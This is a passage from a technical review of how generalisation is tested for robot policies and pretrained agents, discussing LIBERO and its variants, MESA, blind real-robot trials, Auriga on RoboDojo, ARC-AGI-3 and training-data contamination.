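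Where a generator exists, organisers can get some of the same protection with less computing power. They can publish the generator and a hash of a secret list of seeds, collect everyone's finished policies, and then reveal the list. The hash proves that they did not change the seeds after seeing the policies, and anyone can then repeat the test and examine the failures. Participants run their own training, so the organisers need only enough computing power for the test episodes. But they have to trust participants to respect the limits on training, and with policies built on pretrained models, nobody may know exactly what the training data included. The method also keeps only the individual levels secret, so developers can still study the generator and exploit its regularities, which is harder to do with games they have never seen.

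## Robot benchmarks whose test tasks repeat the training tasks

Holding out test levels achieves little if they are almost copies of the training levels, as they are in LIBERO, the benchmark researchers most often use to compare vision-language-action models (VLAs) in simulation.

Developers usually build a VLA from a model already trained on large amounts of text and images. They then train it to imitate demonstrations, which are recordings of a robot arm completing a task, often under a person's remote control. The VLA receives camera images, a written instruction such as "pick up the alphabet soup", and usually the positions of the robot's joints, and it outputs several movements at a time. This training uses no reward, so tests usually report the success rate rather than the return.

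### What the standard test repeats

LIBERO's standard test has 40 tasks in four suites. The Spatial suite varies where an object is, the Object suite varies which object to pick up, the Goal suite sets different tasks in one scene, and the Long suite has tasks with several steps. Developers train a policy on demonstrations of all 40 tasks and then test it on the same tasks, with 50 episodes per task. *ZERITH V2.5* (2026), for example, used 1,693 demonstrations for training.

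*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a task by its instruction, surroundings, objects, starting arrangement and success condition. In LIBERO, only the starting arrangement of the objects differs between training and test, and their starting positions change so little that a person can hardly see the difference. By Kirk and colleagues' classification, this is interpolation along a single factor, the easiest kind of test.

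The standard test is still a useful check that training worked, but it can no longer distinguish between good methods. *ΔWAM* (2026) lists the best reported result as 98.6% and its own as 98.2%, a difference of eight episodes out of 2,000. A policy that replayed one memorised movement per task, with small corrections, might also score well.

### Changing the tasks

To test whether policies do more than replay movements, Zhou and colleagues changed the LIBERO tasks in five ways. They altered the colour, texture or size of objects, moved objects, reworded instructions, replaced the surroundings, or set a different task made from familiar parts. They ran 50 episodes per task on each of three VLAs: the open-source OpenVLA, and π0 and π0.5 from Physical Intelligence. OpenVLA had a separate version for each of the four suites, while π0 and π0.5 each had one version for all four.

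Policies with standard scores above 90% fell to zero or nearly zero when objects moved or the task changed. The main exception was π0.5, which kept a 38% success rate on the Goal suite under position changes, where OpenVLA and π0 scored zero. In a separate experiment, the researchers moved the target object further and further from its usual place. OpenVLA and π0 stopped succeeding soon after it had moved 0.2 of the simulator's distance units, and π0.5 lasted until about 0.4. (The effect of rewording is less clear, because the paper's introduction reports severe sensitivity to it and the results section reports apparent stability.)

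### What a collapse proves

A score of zero on the changed tasks does not by itself show that a policy memorised the original ones, because moving an object can also make it harder to reach, for example by putting a coin on a high ledge. Zhou and colleagues designed every changed task to be physically possible, but some may still be much harder than the originals.

In one example, a policy could put a bowl on the stove and could turn on the stove, but consistently failed when the instruction combined the two. A longer task offers more chances to fail, but a policy that completes each step 90% of the time should complete both about 81% of the time. Consistent failure is far worse than that, although the second step may be harder because it begins from an unfamiliar arm position.

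The robot's movements are better evidence than its score. When the target had moved, the arm went to the old location, whereas a policy that had found the object but couldn't grasp it would have gone to the new one. Zhou and colleagues also removed the target, which was salad dressing. When instructed to pick it up, the arm still reached for the dressing's usual place and grasped at the air. When they put alphabet soup there instead, the arm grasped the soup. In another test they replaced the instruction with random letters, and the arm fetched the salad dressing with almost the same movements as before.

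These diagnostic tests indicate what controls the arm, but Zhou and colleagues present them as examples, without success rates. The tests also have no correct answer. LIBERO's demonstrations show robots completing tasks, so the policies had no chance to learn to wait when an object is missing or an instruction is meaningless.

*Encoded but Not in Control* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that avoids both problems. The test keeps each scene from the Object suite fixed and changes the instruction to name another object in it. The new target was visible, within reach and present somewhere in the training data, so the instruction could be carried out. The four policies reached for the old target in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials and completed the new task in at most 11.5%. On physical robots in six scenes, π0.5 reached for the old target in 80.8% of trials and GR00T N1.7, a VLA from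 Nvidia, in 94.2%. Difficulty does not explain this well, because if the new object were merely hard to grasp, the policies would still have reached for it.

VLAs tested on LIBERO respond to language, but where training always paired a scene with one task, the scene usually determines what the robot does. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran OpenVLA-OFT, an improved OpenVLA, with blank instructions and came close to concluding that VLAs ignore language. The model's score on the Object suite hardly changed, and only the Long suite showed a significant drop. But when Jiang and colleagues replaced instructions with unrelated sentences, π0.5's success rate fell from 98.2% to 64.9% on the Object suite and from 98.0% to 11.7% on the Goal suite. Every task in the Goal suite has the same scene, so only the instruction can identify the right task.

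### Two kinds of LIBERO-Plus score

Fei and colleagues changed seven factors in the LIBERO tasks: object layout, camera view, the arm's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, lighting, background and image noise. The resulting benchmark has 10,030 variants. OpenVLA-OFT solves 97.1% of the original tasks but 69.6% of the variants. It solves 93.3% of the variants with new backgrounds, but only 56.4% with new camera views and 31.9% with new starting poses. It solves 79.5% with reworded instructions, but a policy that infers the task from the scene would also do well there.

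They then used the same automatic pipeline to produce more than 20,000 training demonstrations. They trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on these, and later papers call it OpenVLA-OFT+. As a result, some LIBERO-Plus scores now come from policies trained on the original LIBERO demonstrations alone, and others from policies also trained on demonstrations that contain the changes. Wei, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Libra-VLA*, report both kinds of score for their own policy. The table adds their result for π0.5 and one from *Leap-VLA* (2026), which trained only on LIBERO. All figures are success rates in per cent.

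| Policy | Training demonstrations | All variants | New camera view | New starting pose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | LIBERO | 69.6 | 56.4 | 31.9 |
| *Leap-VLA* | LIBERO | 69.2 | 77.2 | 68.4 |
| Libra-VLA | LIBERO | 79.5 | 68.9 | 48.8 |
| π0.5 | LIBERO-Plus | 75.7 | 70.3 | 41.7 |
| OpenVLA-OFT+ | LIBERO-Plus | 79.5 | 92.8 | 30.3 |
| Libra-VLA | LIBERO-Plus | 82.3 | 94.5 | 41.8 |

OpenVLA-OFT+ has the same total as Libra-VLA trained on LIBERO, but this does not make them equally good. A new camera view is close to an in-distribution test for OpenVLA-OFT+, just as a moved coin is for an agent trained with moved coins. It is an unfamiliar kind of change for Libra-VLA, so the two scores do not belong in one ranking.

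Libra-VLA's two rows show how much its scores depend on the training set. The extra demonstrations raised its camera score by 25.6 points but lowered its starting-pose score by 7.0 points and its score on reworded instructions from 92.7% to 83.2%. The total rose by only 2.8 points, so it does not reflect the size of these changes.

*X-World* (2026) leaves OpenVLA-OFT+ out of its zero-shot comparison for this reason. Shi, Zhao and colleagues (2026) state clearly in *Recompose and Refine Latent Reasoning Flows for Vision-Language-Action Models* that they train each policy only on the matching LIBERO suite and use the changed tasks only for testing. Their policy scores 77.3%. Even then, the restriction to LIBERO applies only to the last stage of training, not to the underlying model's pretraining.

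Other recent results lie in a similar range. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports 96.75% on LIBERO and 80.03% on LIBERO-Plus for the same trained policy. *Dynin-Robotics* (2026) reports 98.1% and 73.0%, with camera views (59.8%) and starting poses (48.2%) among its weakest factors on LIBERO-Plus. *ΔWAM* has the highest LIBERO-Plus score, 87.8%. It trained on "the official demonstrations", and if those are LIBERO's, its score is also the best zero-shot result of the group.

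These scores suggest that the changed tasks are not simply too hard. Two of the policies that trained on varied camera views, OpenVLA-OFT+ and Libra-VLA, solve more than 90% of the camera variants, so nearly all of those views contain enough information to do the task. *ΔWAM* solves 96.2% of the starting-pose variants, so few of them are close to impossible, even though extra training did not help much with them. *ΔWAM* is still weak on new viewpoints and large rearrangements of objects.

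Comparing one factor with another is harder. *RoboSeed* cautions that the categories differ in difficulty, and there is no common scale for comparing a large camera movement with a change in lighting. The benchmark's five difficulty levels have a related problem, because Fei and colleagues set them by how often four existing policies succeeded. *Leap-VLA*'s fall from 80.4% at level 1 to 53.3% at level 5 therefore partly measures how similar its weaknesses are to those of the four policies.

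Changing one factor at a time also gives too favourable a picture of tests where several change together. Suppose a policy succeeds at rate s₀ with no change, s₁ with one change and s₂ with another. If the two changes reduce success independently, the rate with both should be:

expected rate with both changes = s₁ × s₂ / s₀

This rule gives OpenVLA-OFT a score of about 47% with both a new camera view and a new layout, based on its scores from an earlier set of tests (97.1% with no change, 59.7% with the new camera view and 77.1% with the new layout). When Fei and colleagues combined changes in pairs, OpenVLA-OFT consistently did worse than the rule predicts.

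### Changes in the middle of an episode

A policy that fails on a changed task might also have failed without the change. *LIBERO-MAX* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect of the change alone by running each case twice. The first run proceeds normally. The second starts from the same state and replays the first run's actions until the gripper nears the target. Then something changes, for example the target moves or the camera shifts, and the policy has to continue. The benchmark has 8,000 such pairs, covering eight kinds of change.

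All 14 policies did worse after the change, by 11.0 to 25.7 percentage points. Each case was run with and without the change, so the successes lost and gained can be counted separately. MolmoAct2, the best policy, fell from 80.3% to 66.9%. It solved 5,091 cases in both runs, 1,336 only without the change, and 264 only with it. The change therefore broke 20.8% of its successes. SmolVLA had the smallest drop in points, from 26.1% to 15.0%, but it lost 56.1% of its successes. Its low starting score left it few points to lose, and a small generalisation gap is hard to interpret for the same reason.

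The largest losses came from moving the target or its destination (21.2 to 52.4 points) and from changes to the camera or its image quality (13.3 to 49.7 points). Changes in appearance mostly did less harm. LIBERO-Plus also found that current policies struggle more with geometry and viewpoint than with colours and lighting. Pairing doesn't make the tasks equally difficult, however, because an object that moves during a reach requires a correction that the uninterrupted task doesn't. Many policies also plan several movements at once, so the robot may carry out outdated movements before it receives a new image. Zhang and colleagues varied how often the policies received new images, but the loss remained at every setting.

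### MESA and the scrambled instruction

All the LIBERO variants inherit LIBERO's training data, in which the scene alone often reveals the task. *MESA* (Wilcox, Chang and colleagues, 2026) replaces that data as well. Its training set for a one-armed robot has 7,000 demonstrations of 70 tasks, and it has a similar set for a two-armed robot. The paper criticises the LIBERO variants because every current policy scores near zero on them, which is fair for the hardest changes in LIBERO-PRO but not for LIBERO-Plus.

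Every scene contains several objects and destinations that training tasks have paired. If the instruction is to put an apple in a box, the scene might also contain a tomato, a tray and a pan, so the picture alone does not determine the task. Each policy gets 50 episodes per task, and all policies start from the same saved arrangements.

To check that policies really need the instruction, Wilcox and colleagues ran a control with π0.5 on the one-armed tasks:

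1. Run the policy on the test episodes with the correct instructions and record its success rate.
2. Run the test again, but give the policy an instruction drawn at random from the whole benchmark.
3. Keep judging success by the original task. If the original task was to put the apple in the box, only that counts.
4. Compare the two success rates. If the policy had been inferring the task from the scene, they would be about the same.

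The success rate fell substantially when the instructions were scrambled, and the policy succeeded only when it happened to choose the right task. OpenVLA-OFT does about as well on LIBERO's Object suite without instructions as with them, so that suite would fail an equivalent check with blank instructions.

A drop in this control shows that the instruction matters, but not that the policy follows it. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, unrelated sentences lowered success even for policies that kept reaching for the old target when the instruction named a new one. Wilcox and colleagues therefore also record when a policy completes a wrong task, and define the language-following rate as:

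L = S / (S + D)

S is the rate at which the policy completes the requested task, and D is the rate at which it completes another possible task in the scene. The table gives π0.5's one-armed results in per cent.

| Suite | What is new | Success rate | Language-following rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | Only the other objects and the arrangement | 62.8 | 87.6 |
| Spatial | Target on the other half of the table | 68.6 | 84.5 |
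| Instance | Unfamiliar versions of familiar objects | 55.4 | 76.9 |
| Composite | New combinations of familiar steps | 46.7 | 81.5 |
| Category | Kinds of object absent from the training set | 26.4 | 44.1 |

The average of 52.0% is the best of the six policies that trained on the one-armed set. (The Spatial score is higher than the in-distribution score because the Spatial suite has only ten tasks, which are easier on average. Comparing policies on the same tasks with and without the shift usually reveals a loss.)

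Working backwards from the formula gives a D of about 9% on the in-distribution tasks, so π0.5 completes some task in 72% of episodes, usually the right one. On new categories, D is about 33%. The policy still completes some task in 60% of episodes, but more often than not it is the wrong one. Most of the extra failures on new categories therefore come from choosing the wrong object or destination, and fewer come from poor control of the arm. The measure does not cover episodes in which the robot completes no task.

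On the two-armed tasks, π0.5 has the best average at 48.7%, but it scores only 18.6% on new categories. GPT-6.1-Sol, a general-purpose model that controls the robot through tool calls and was not trained on MESA data, scored 52.4% on new categories and 41.2% on the in-distribution tasks. The new-category suite has a larger share of pick-and-place tasks, which the model does much better than passing objects between hands, so the higher score does not show that unfamiliar objects are easier for it. If its success rate on each type of task had stayed the same as in distribution, it would have scored about 45% on the new-category suite. The model was also too slow to run in real time.

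MESA also has limits. Wilcox and colleagues deliberately kept the camera and background nearly constant, so the benchmark does not test the camera changes that cause many failures in LIBERO-Plus. The new object categories consist mainly of AI-generated 3D models, so the kind of object and the source of the models change together. One generator also still produces both the training and the test scenes.

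### Tests on physical robots

Unlike a simulated kitchen, a real one can't be regenerated from a seed, so the claim that a robot has never seen it depends on records. A convincing record would show that none of the training demonstrations came from that kitchen, include photographs from the robot's own cameras, and list everything that people moved or removed before the test. For objects, it should name the closest item in the training data. MESA's categories also help here, because a mug of a new shape is a much smaller change than the first mug the robot has ever seen. Large shared datasets make such records difficult to produce. Wilcox and colleagues point out that it is so unclear what DROID, a large collection of real robot recordings, covers that researchers can hardly guarantee that a setting is absent from it.

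Resetting the scene exactly after each attempt is also difficult. If the cup is two centimetres closer for one policy than for another, the comparison is unfair, and a person who hopes one policy will win may unintentionally place the cup where it helps that policy. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) recommends overlaying a saved image of the starting scene on the live camera picture, or marking positions in the scene, so that the operator can match the arrangement. It also recommends that the person who designed the behaviour write detailed success criteria in advance and that somebody else judge the attempts. People who collected the demonstrations are poor choices for setting up the test because they know which arrangements suit the robot.

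Xu, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *The Gaussian Is Enough*, used a blind procedure of this kind for 1,250 trials on five two-armed tasks. For each starting arrangement, they ran every policy in random order before moving on to the next, and the operator did not know which policy was running. Gradual changes in lighting, wear or the operator's attention therefore affected all the policies about equally. The researchers were testing an alternative to the random noise from which many robot policies generate their movements. The alternative had clearly helped policies trained from scratch, but it made no detectable difference to fine-tuned pretrained policies or made them worse. Blind testing is particularly valuable when people expect an idea to work, as they did here.

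*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (Toyota Research Institute LBM Team, 2025) is a larger study, with 1,800 blind, randomised trials on real robots, 50 for each combination of task, policy and condition. It compares policies trained on one task with policies trained first on hundreds of tasks and then on that one. On physical robots, the broadly trained policies were significantly better on two of three familiar tasks under normal conditions, and on two of five under changed conditions. In simulation, they did better on three of 16 tasks under normal conditions and ten of 16 under changed conditions, which is stronger evidence that broad training helps policies cope with change. The study's "unseen" tasks do not test zero-shot transfer, because they were left out only of the broad training, and the policies then trained on demonstrations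 of them.

The stopping rule also has to be the same. In one result that puzzled the team, policies were better at turning a mug the right way up on the real robot than in simulation, where the task should have been easier. Simulated episodes ended after a fixed time, but on the real robot the operator decided when to stop. When the team applied the simulator's time limit to the real recordings, the real robot's success rate fell to a level similar to the simulator's.

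Blinding becomes harder with many policies. *Rethinking Visual-Language-Action Model Scaling* (2026) divides them into random groups and gives each policy an alias. A computer picks the next policy from a shuffled queue, and the operator only runs and records the trial. Breaks between groups reduce fatigue. This procedure protects comparisons within a group well, but policies in different groups run at different times, so a change in the lab between sessions could affect one group and not the other.

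Automation can remove the operator's influence almost entirely. *AutoEval* (2025) uses learned policies to reset the scene and learned detectors to judge success, so a robot can run tests day and night. The detectors may make more mistakes with some policies than with others, so people should check a sample of the results for each policy. *ScaleEvals* (2026) avoids resets. Each of five policies starts with an identical scene and gets the same amount of time, and barriers keep the objects within reach. After the first attempt, however, each attempt starts from the arrangement the previous one left, so a policy that handles objects poorly may end up with harder tasks.

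*RoboArena* (2025) lets evaluators at many institutions choose their own scene and task instead of using standard scenes. Each evaluator runs two policies without knowing which is which and records which did better. Combining many comparisons gives a ranking across far more varied conditions than one laboratory could build, but the ranking cannot be used to identify which change made a policy fail.

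Wilcox and colleagues compared RoboArena's ranking with MESA's and found broad agreement, with π0.5 first in both. The main disagreement was over a version of π0 without robot pretraining, which placed above π0 in RoboArena but below it in the one-armed MESA test. The comparison covers only five methods, though, and used different policies for each benchmark, one set trained on real recordings and the other on MESA's demonstrations. When Wilcox and colleagues ran three of the real-world policies directly in MESA, each completed less than 2% of the intermediate steps, too little to rank them.

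## Policies built on pretrained models

Good records can show that a VLA never trained on demonstrations from a particular kitchen, but not what the underlying model learned earlier from text, images and video collected across the web. Language models that play games or operate software raise the same problem. In CoinRun, the training set C_train is a list of seeds that anyone can compare with the test seeds. Nobody outside OpenAI can list GPT-6's training data in this way, and OpenAI itself may not know whether any document in that data describes the test.

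### Three claims under one name

Papers about these policies use "zero-shot" for at least three different claims:

- **No training on the test task.** The developers did not train the policy on the task, or use trial runs to write instructions or code for it.
- **No demonstrations.** The policy receives no worked examples of the task during the test.
- **No exposure in pretraining.** The data behind the underlying model did not contain the task.

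A policy can satisfy one of these and fail another. *Auriga Technical Report* (2026), published in November, compares several methods for controlling a robot with a general-purpose model on RoboDojo, a benchmark of 42 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot. The table shows how the report classifies five of these methods.

| Method | Trials on the test task beforehand | Demonstrations during the test |
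|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, basic setup | No | No |
| GPT-6 Astra with example images | No | Yes |
| EmbodiedEvo | Yes | No |
| PyRUA-Lean | Not reported | No |
| Auriga | No | No |

All five use GPT-6 Astra, and the comparison has no column for that model's pretraining data. The Auriga team explicitly leaves this out.

"No exposure" also needs a careful definition, because people use pretrained models for the relevant knowledge they already contain. If a model has to hang mugs on a rack, it is fine for its pretraining data to include text about mugs. The benchmark's source code or recordings of successful attempts in the same scenes would be a much bigger concern. "No exposure" can reasonably mean that the pretraining data did not include the test levels, their solutions or the code that scores them.

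### Auriga's protocol

Auriga is a harness, the software that connects a model to its environment and determines what the model sees, which tools it can use and what it remembers. It gives GPT-6 Astra 3D measurements of the scene, lets the model preview a movement before the robot makes it, and stops the robot when the movement goes wrong. The protocol has three conditions:

1. Before the test, nobody explores the target task or runs trials on it to develop prompts, programs or skills for that task. This also rules out practice on other layouts of the same task.
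2. The agent receives no demonstrations.
3. The agent attempts each case once, without a reset, and the result counts whatever it is.

Each case combines a task instruction with a specific scene variant, random seed and layout, so moving a cup makes it a different case. The full test has 50 cases per task for each of three evaluation seeds, or 6,300 in total. The team reruns a case only if a technical fault ends it before the benchmark scores it. During a case, the model can write and revise programs and recover from a failed grasp, but it carries no plans, code or memories into the next case, as a zero-shot test requires.

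Auriga succeeded in 57.7% of cases across RoboDojo's 42 tasks. The main weakness is that the team tracked progress on RoboDojo while revising the harness over 13 iterations, using failures to find missing abilities such as 3D localisation. Success was 36.2% at iteration 4. The team reports that the harness contains no task-specific code, which is compatible with the wording of the first condition. But RoboDojo's scores guided development, so it served as a validation set and 57.7% is not a fully held-out result.

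The Auriga team holds PyRUA-Lean to a stricter standard than its own method. It marks PyRUA-Lean's preparation as "not reported" because the developers do not say whether trials on the test tasks influenced their shared tools. Such trials did influence Auriga's shared tools, and by the same standard its entry should mention this.

The team's results on a second benchmark, RoboCasa365, are better evidence that the harness transfers. Auriga controlled a one-armed robot on a mobile base in ten simulated kitchens and succeeded in 73.2% of 250 episodes. But none of the three conditions limits what the agent can learn from the benchmark during an episode. RoboCasa365 supplies the source code of each task's success check and the current values of the conditions it tests. For example, when Auriga had to turn off a stove, it could read from these values that the burner was still on. A robot in a real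 kitchen would not have this information, so the protocol should also list everything the agent can read.

### Disclosing the overlap

When overlap is unavoidable, researchers can describe it and limit their claim accordingly. Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) do this well in *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*. They trained Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open-weight language model, on 363 office tasks involving spreadsheets, calendars, files and web browsers. They first trained it to imitate 3,000 successful runs by another model, Kimi K2.6, and then used reinforcement learning on the same tasks. The table gives the model's success rates in per cent before and after training.

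| Test | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out tasks from the same collection | 10.0 | 27.5 | 17.5 |
| Toolathlon (long tasks with many software tools) | 22.2 | 31.8 | 9.6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (fixing problems in software projects) | 20.5 | 26.3 | 5.8 |
| τ²-Bench (conversations with users, using tools) | 54.8 | 60.1 | 5.3 |
| BFCL-V4 (calling software functions) | 55.7 | 59.2 | 3.5 |
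| Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line work) | 44.9 | 47.7 | 2.8 |

Mehta and colleagues treat the held-out tasks only as a check that training worked, because those tasks share tools and scoring habits with the training set. For the five outside benchmarks, they disclose the following:

- Toolathlon inspired the training collection, which reuses some of its tool servers and tool schemas (the formal descriptions of what each tool accepts).
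- They considered Toolathlon scores when they chose the base model's family and the model to imitate.
- No task or scoring program from an outside benchmark entered training, and after those early choices no outside score influenced the reward, the training settings, the choice of checkpoint or the stopping point.
- The other benchmarks also share some abilities, and in places some tools, with the training tasks.
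- They cannot inspect Qwen's pretraining data, so they do not claim that the model had never seen the benchmarks.

They can still claim that the trained model performs differently from the base model after training that excluded the benchmarks' tasks and scoring programs. The evidence supports this claim, which is much narrower than "the agent generalises to unseen tasks".

The disclosure also helps readers interpret the individual gains. The largest gain on an outside benchmark is on Toolathlon, where familiar tools may have helped. The researchers also chose the model to imitate partly for its Toolathlon score, which could have helped because that model's habits presumably suit the benchmark. The gain on SWE-Bench Pro is smaller but stronger evidence of transfer, because the training set contained no software engineering. It's still unclear how much of that gain comes from skill and how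 much from effort. During training, low-scoring attempts earned some reward just for calling tools and finishing normally, and the researchers did not test a version without this reward. All the results come from a single training run.

### Comparing with the untrained base model

Mehta and colleagues can make their claim without knowing what is in Qwen's pretraining data because they compare two versions of the same model. If J is the average score on a task that the further training excluded, the quantity of interest is:

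gain on the excluded task = J(after further training) − J(base model)

The base model and the trained model had the same pretraining. If the base model could already answer some test questions, that raises both scores and can't by itself explain the difference between them. The trained model's score alone would mix what it learned in pretraining with what it learned afterwards. Comparing two harnesses for the same model also keeps pretraining constant. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 22.5% of RoboDojo cases with the benchmark's reference harness, so prior exposure alone is a poor explanation for Auriga's 57.7%, although Auriga also ran the model at a higher reasoning setting.

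In *MindTopo*, Ge, Liu and colleagues (2026) used this comparison to test transfer between visual puzzles. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct, a small model that accepts images, on four types of puzzle and tested it on a fifth. They did this five times, leaving out a different type each time. The table gives the percentage of correct answers and, for reference, the results for models trained directly on each puzzle type.

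| Excluded puzzle | Base model | Trained on the other four | Trained on this puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beads: read the order of colours on a tangled string | 9.3 | 26.5 | 34.7 |
| Knots: judge whether ropes are knotted or linked | 11.2 | 15.5 | 42.7 |
| Assembly: find the separable part of a piece of furniture | 32.1 | 31.3 | 38.5 |
| Sheep: work out which animals can escape a fence | 9.4 | 8.9 | 25.3 |
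| 2D maze: find which points are connected | 9.2 | 8.2 | 10.1 |

Training on other puzzles produced a large gain only on the bead puzzle. The knot score rose by about four points, and the other three scores hardly changed or fell slightly. Without the base scores, a reader might take 31.3% on the assembly puzzle as the best example of transfer, even though training on other puzzles added nothing there.

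Comparing trained models with their base model can also show that training hurt performance. Ge and colleagues tested the same trained models on three puzzle types that none of them had trained on. On one, which requires following marked points on a sheet of paper as it folds, the base model scored 19.6%, while the trained models scored between 0.4% and 6.5%. Scores on a 3D maze barely changed. On counting holes, the trained models scored between 0% and 8.4%, compared with 0.1% for the base model.

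The reward penalised answers in an invalid format, so a model could improve over its base model on an excluded puzzle by learning the answer format, without learning to reason better. Reporting the share of valid answers before and after training would help to separate these effects. Prior exposure can also affect the size of the gain, since training may make it easier for a model to use what it had already partly learned.

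Another reason to give small differences in the table little weight is that the base model and the models trained on the other puzzles were apparently tested on different portions of the excluded puzzle's data. The researchers also reserved a fifth of that data for validation, so if the validation results influenced any choice, the excluded puzzle was not completely held out. All five puzzles require a single answer to a question about images. The experiment did not include MindTopo's interactive tasks, so it is only indirect evidence about policies that act over many steps.

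### Private and newly made environments

Comparing a policy with its base model shows what further training added, but not whether the base model is solving unfamiliar problems. To test that, researchers need environments that pretraining could not have included. They can keep the environments secret, as the organisers of earlier game competitions did, or make them after the model's training data was collected.

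ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, combines both approaches. Its games are turn-based and played on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The agent gets no instructions and must work out the rules and the goal. Each game has several stages, and later stages build on what the player learned in earlier ones. The held-out unit is therefore the whole game, and learning from one stage to the next is adaptation within a single attempt. A stage's score is the ratio of a human reference's number of actions to the agent's, squared, up to a cap, so an agent that needs twice as many actions as the human gets 25%.

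The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), divides the games into 25 public games, 55 semi-private games for testing models through their companies' online services, and 55 fully private games for a competition. The private games are harder than the public ones and deliberately different from them. The designers also check new games for novelty. They consider two games too similar if each takes a 100-line program to solve and one program of 100 lines or fewer can solve both.

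These rules respond to problems with the foundation's earlier benchmarks, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, which use static grid puzzles. Their private puzzles resembled the public ones closely enough that a developer could have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, solve them and train on the verified solutions. The foundation believes something like this happened, intentionally or not. As evidence, it quotes reasoning from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think that matched the number 3 to green and 6 to magenta. This is the benchmark's colour code, but the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the name of the benchmark.

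Public scores can be very misleading about private ones. The foundation released a program that scores 100% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games simply by replaying human moves, and it keeps public scores off its official leaderboard. In late July 2026, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* listed an agent called Tycho with 100% on the public games. The best official score at that time, on the semi-private games, was 30.16%. (The public games are easier, so prior knowledge of them need not explain the whole difference.)

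A smaller gap is harder to interpret. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) describes a puzzle solver whose settings the developers tuned on 120 public puzzles. It scored 76.11% on those and 72.9% on the semi-private ones, which the paper cites as evidence of limited overfitting. With about 120 puzzles in each set, each score has a standard error of about four points, so the data are compatible with no overfitting or with a loss of ten points. The paper also calls a test on ARC-AGI-1 "fully blind" because the developers did not use that benchmark in their design. Even if they did not, its public puzzles may well have been in the pretraining data of the models inside the solver.

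When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50%. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% and Claude Opus 5 at 30.16% in July, GPT-6 at 99.95% in September, and GPT-6.2 at 100% in November. Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 are also above 97%.

The rules changed during this period. At launch, the official leaderboard used a single short prompt for every model and no special harness. ARC Prize now reports results under two conditions, described in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. With the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes, and GPT-6 Astra's best semi-private score was 62.7%. With the Provider Adapter harness, the model also keeps its hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and the best score was 99.9%. The 99.9% score is therefore not directly comparable with the launch scores, but 62.7% is still far above 0.50%.

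The semi-private games could leak, because every test sends them to the servers of the company whose model is being tested. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) acknowledges the same risk for the semi-private puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. However, GPT-6 Astra's results don't look like simple memorisation. A model that had memorised the solutions should not need to preserve its earlier reasoning, but when GPT-6 Astra did not preserve it, the score fell to 62.7% at best and to 17.5% at one of the lower reasoning settings.

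Secrecy also can't rule out practice on similar games. The official leaderboard is meant for models that nobody has prepared for ARC-AGI-3, but outsiders can't check whether a company trained its model on thousands of imitations of its games. The scores are strong evidence that current models can master games they have not seen before, but weaker evidence that they would do as well in a kind of environment no one had prepared them for. ARC Prize points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

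Preparation for some games doesn't always carry over to others, even within the same benchmark. At launch, the foundation asked researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games, then tested the harnesses on the others. With one such harness, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but stayed at 0% on another game. The foundation concludes that these harnesses do not transfer to unseen games, but neither of these games was among the three, so the example shows that transfer was uneven.

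New environments can be kept separate from training data without secrecy, but only for a limited time. Models tested when ARC-AGI-3 launched could not have trained on discussions of it published later. Later models could have trained on the paper, the public games and published solutions. A developer's stated cutoff date does not rule this out if it covers only pretraining, because later stages of training may use newer data. To preserve the separation, organisers have to keep making new games and report results for each batch separately.

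### Altered copies and data searches

Researchers who can't build new environments can alter existing ones, as LIBERO-PRO does for robot tasks. RoboDojo includes 12 tasks with both standard and randomised scenes. Auriga's success rate fell from 52.3% to 45.6% when the scenes were randomised. The success rate of VPP2, a learned robot policy, fell by 33.9 points, from about 46% to 13%. Auriga evidently depends much less than VPP2 on the standard scenes.

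This does not show that the tasks were new to GPT-6 Astra. If its pretraining data included their descriptions or scoring code, that exposure would help in both versions. An altered copy can only detect reliance on something the alteration changes. For example, renaming every object in a game tests whether a policy relies on the names, but a memorised strategy would still work. Changing the rules so that the old strategy fails is a better test for memorised strategies, provided the new version isn't simply harder.

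Searching the training data is the most direct check, but usually only the developer can do it. Downloadable weights don't let outsiders search the data, as Mehta and colleagues found with Qwen. A developer would look for distinctive pieces of the test, such as level files, instructions and scoring code, and then for close paraphrases. For games and robot tasks, the search should also cover images and video, because a recording of someone completing a level may reveal its solution without containing any matching text.

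A match shows that the training data contained part of the test, but not that the policy benefited from it. Finding no match is weaker evidence, because the search may have missed a translation, a video or training examples written by another model that had been exposed to the test. Outsiders can look for signs of exposure in a model's behaviour, such as Gemini's use of the colour code, but they can't tell from those signs how much of the test was in the training data. Developers with access to the training data should publish their search method and mark which test levels had matches, so that others can compare scores on the marked and unmarked levels and decide how much of the result to trust.

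## Giving every method the same test and the same resources

Comparing a trained model with its own base model is fair because the two differ only in the further training. Methods from different laboratories differ in many more ways. If one trained for longer, had a better camera view or got more time per episode, its lead may have nothing to do with the idea its developers want to test.

Researchers who compare methods should therefore keep the following equal, or disclose where they differ:

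- the test levels, including the simulator version, the starting positions and any instructions
- the training levels or demonstrations, or the control that each method has over the generator
- what the policy observes
- the network, and any pretraining behind it
- the effort spent on tuning
- the training budget
- the rules for success and the time limit

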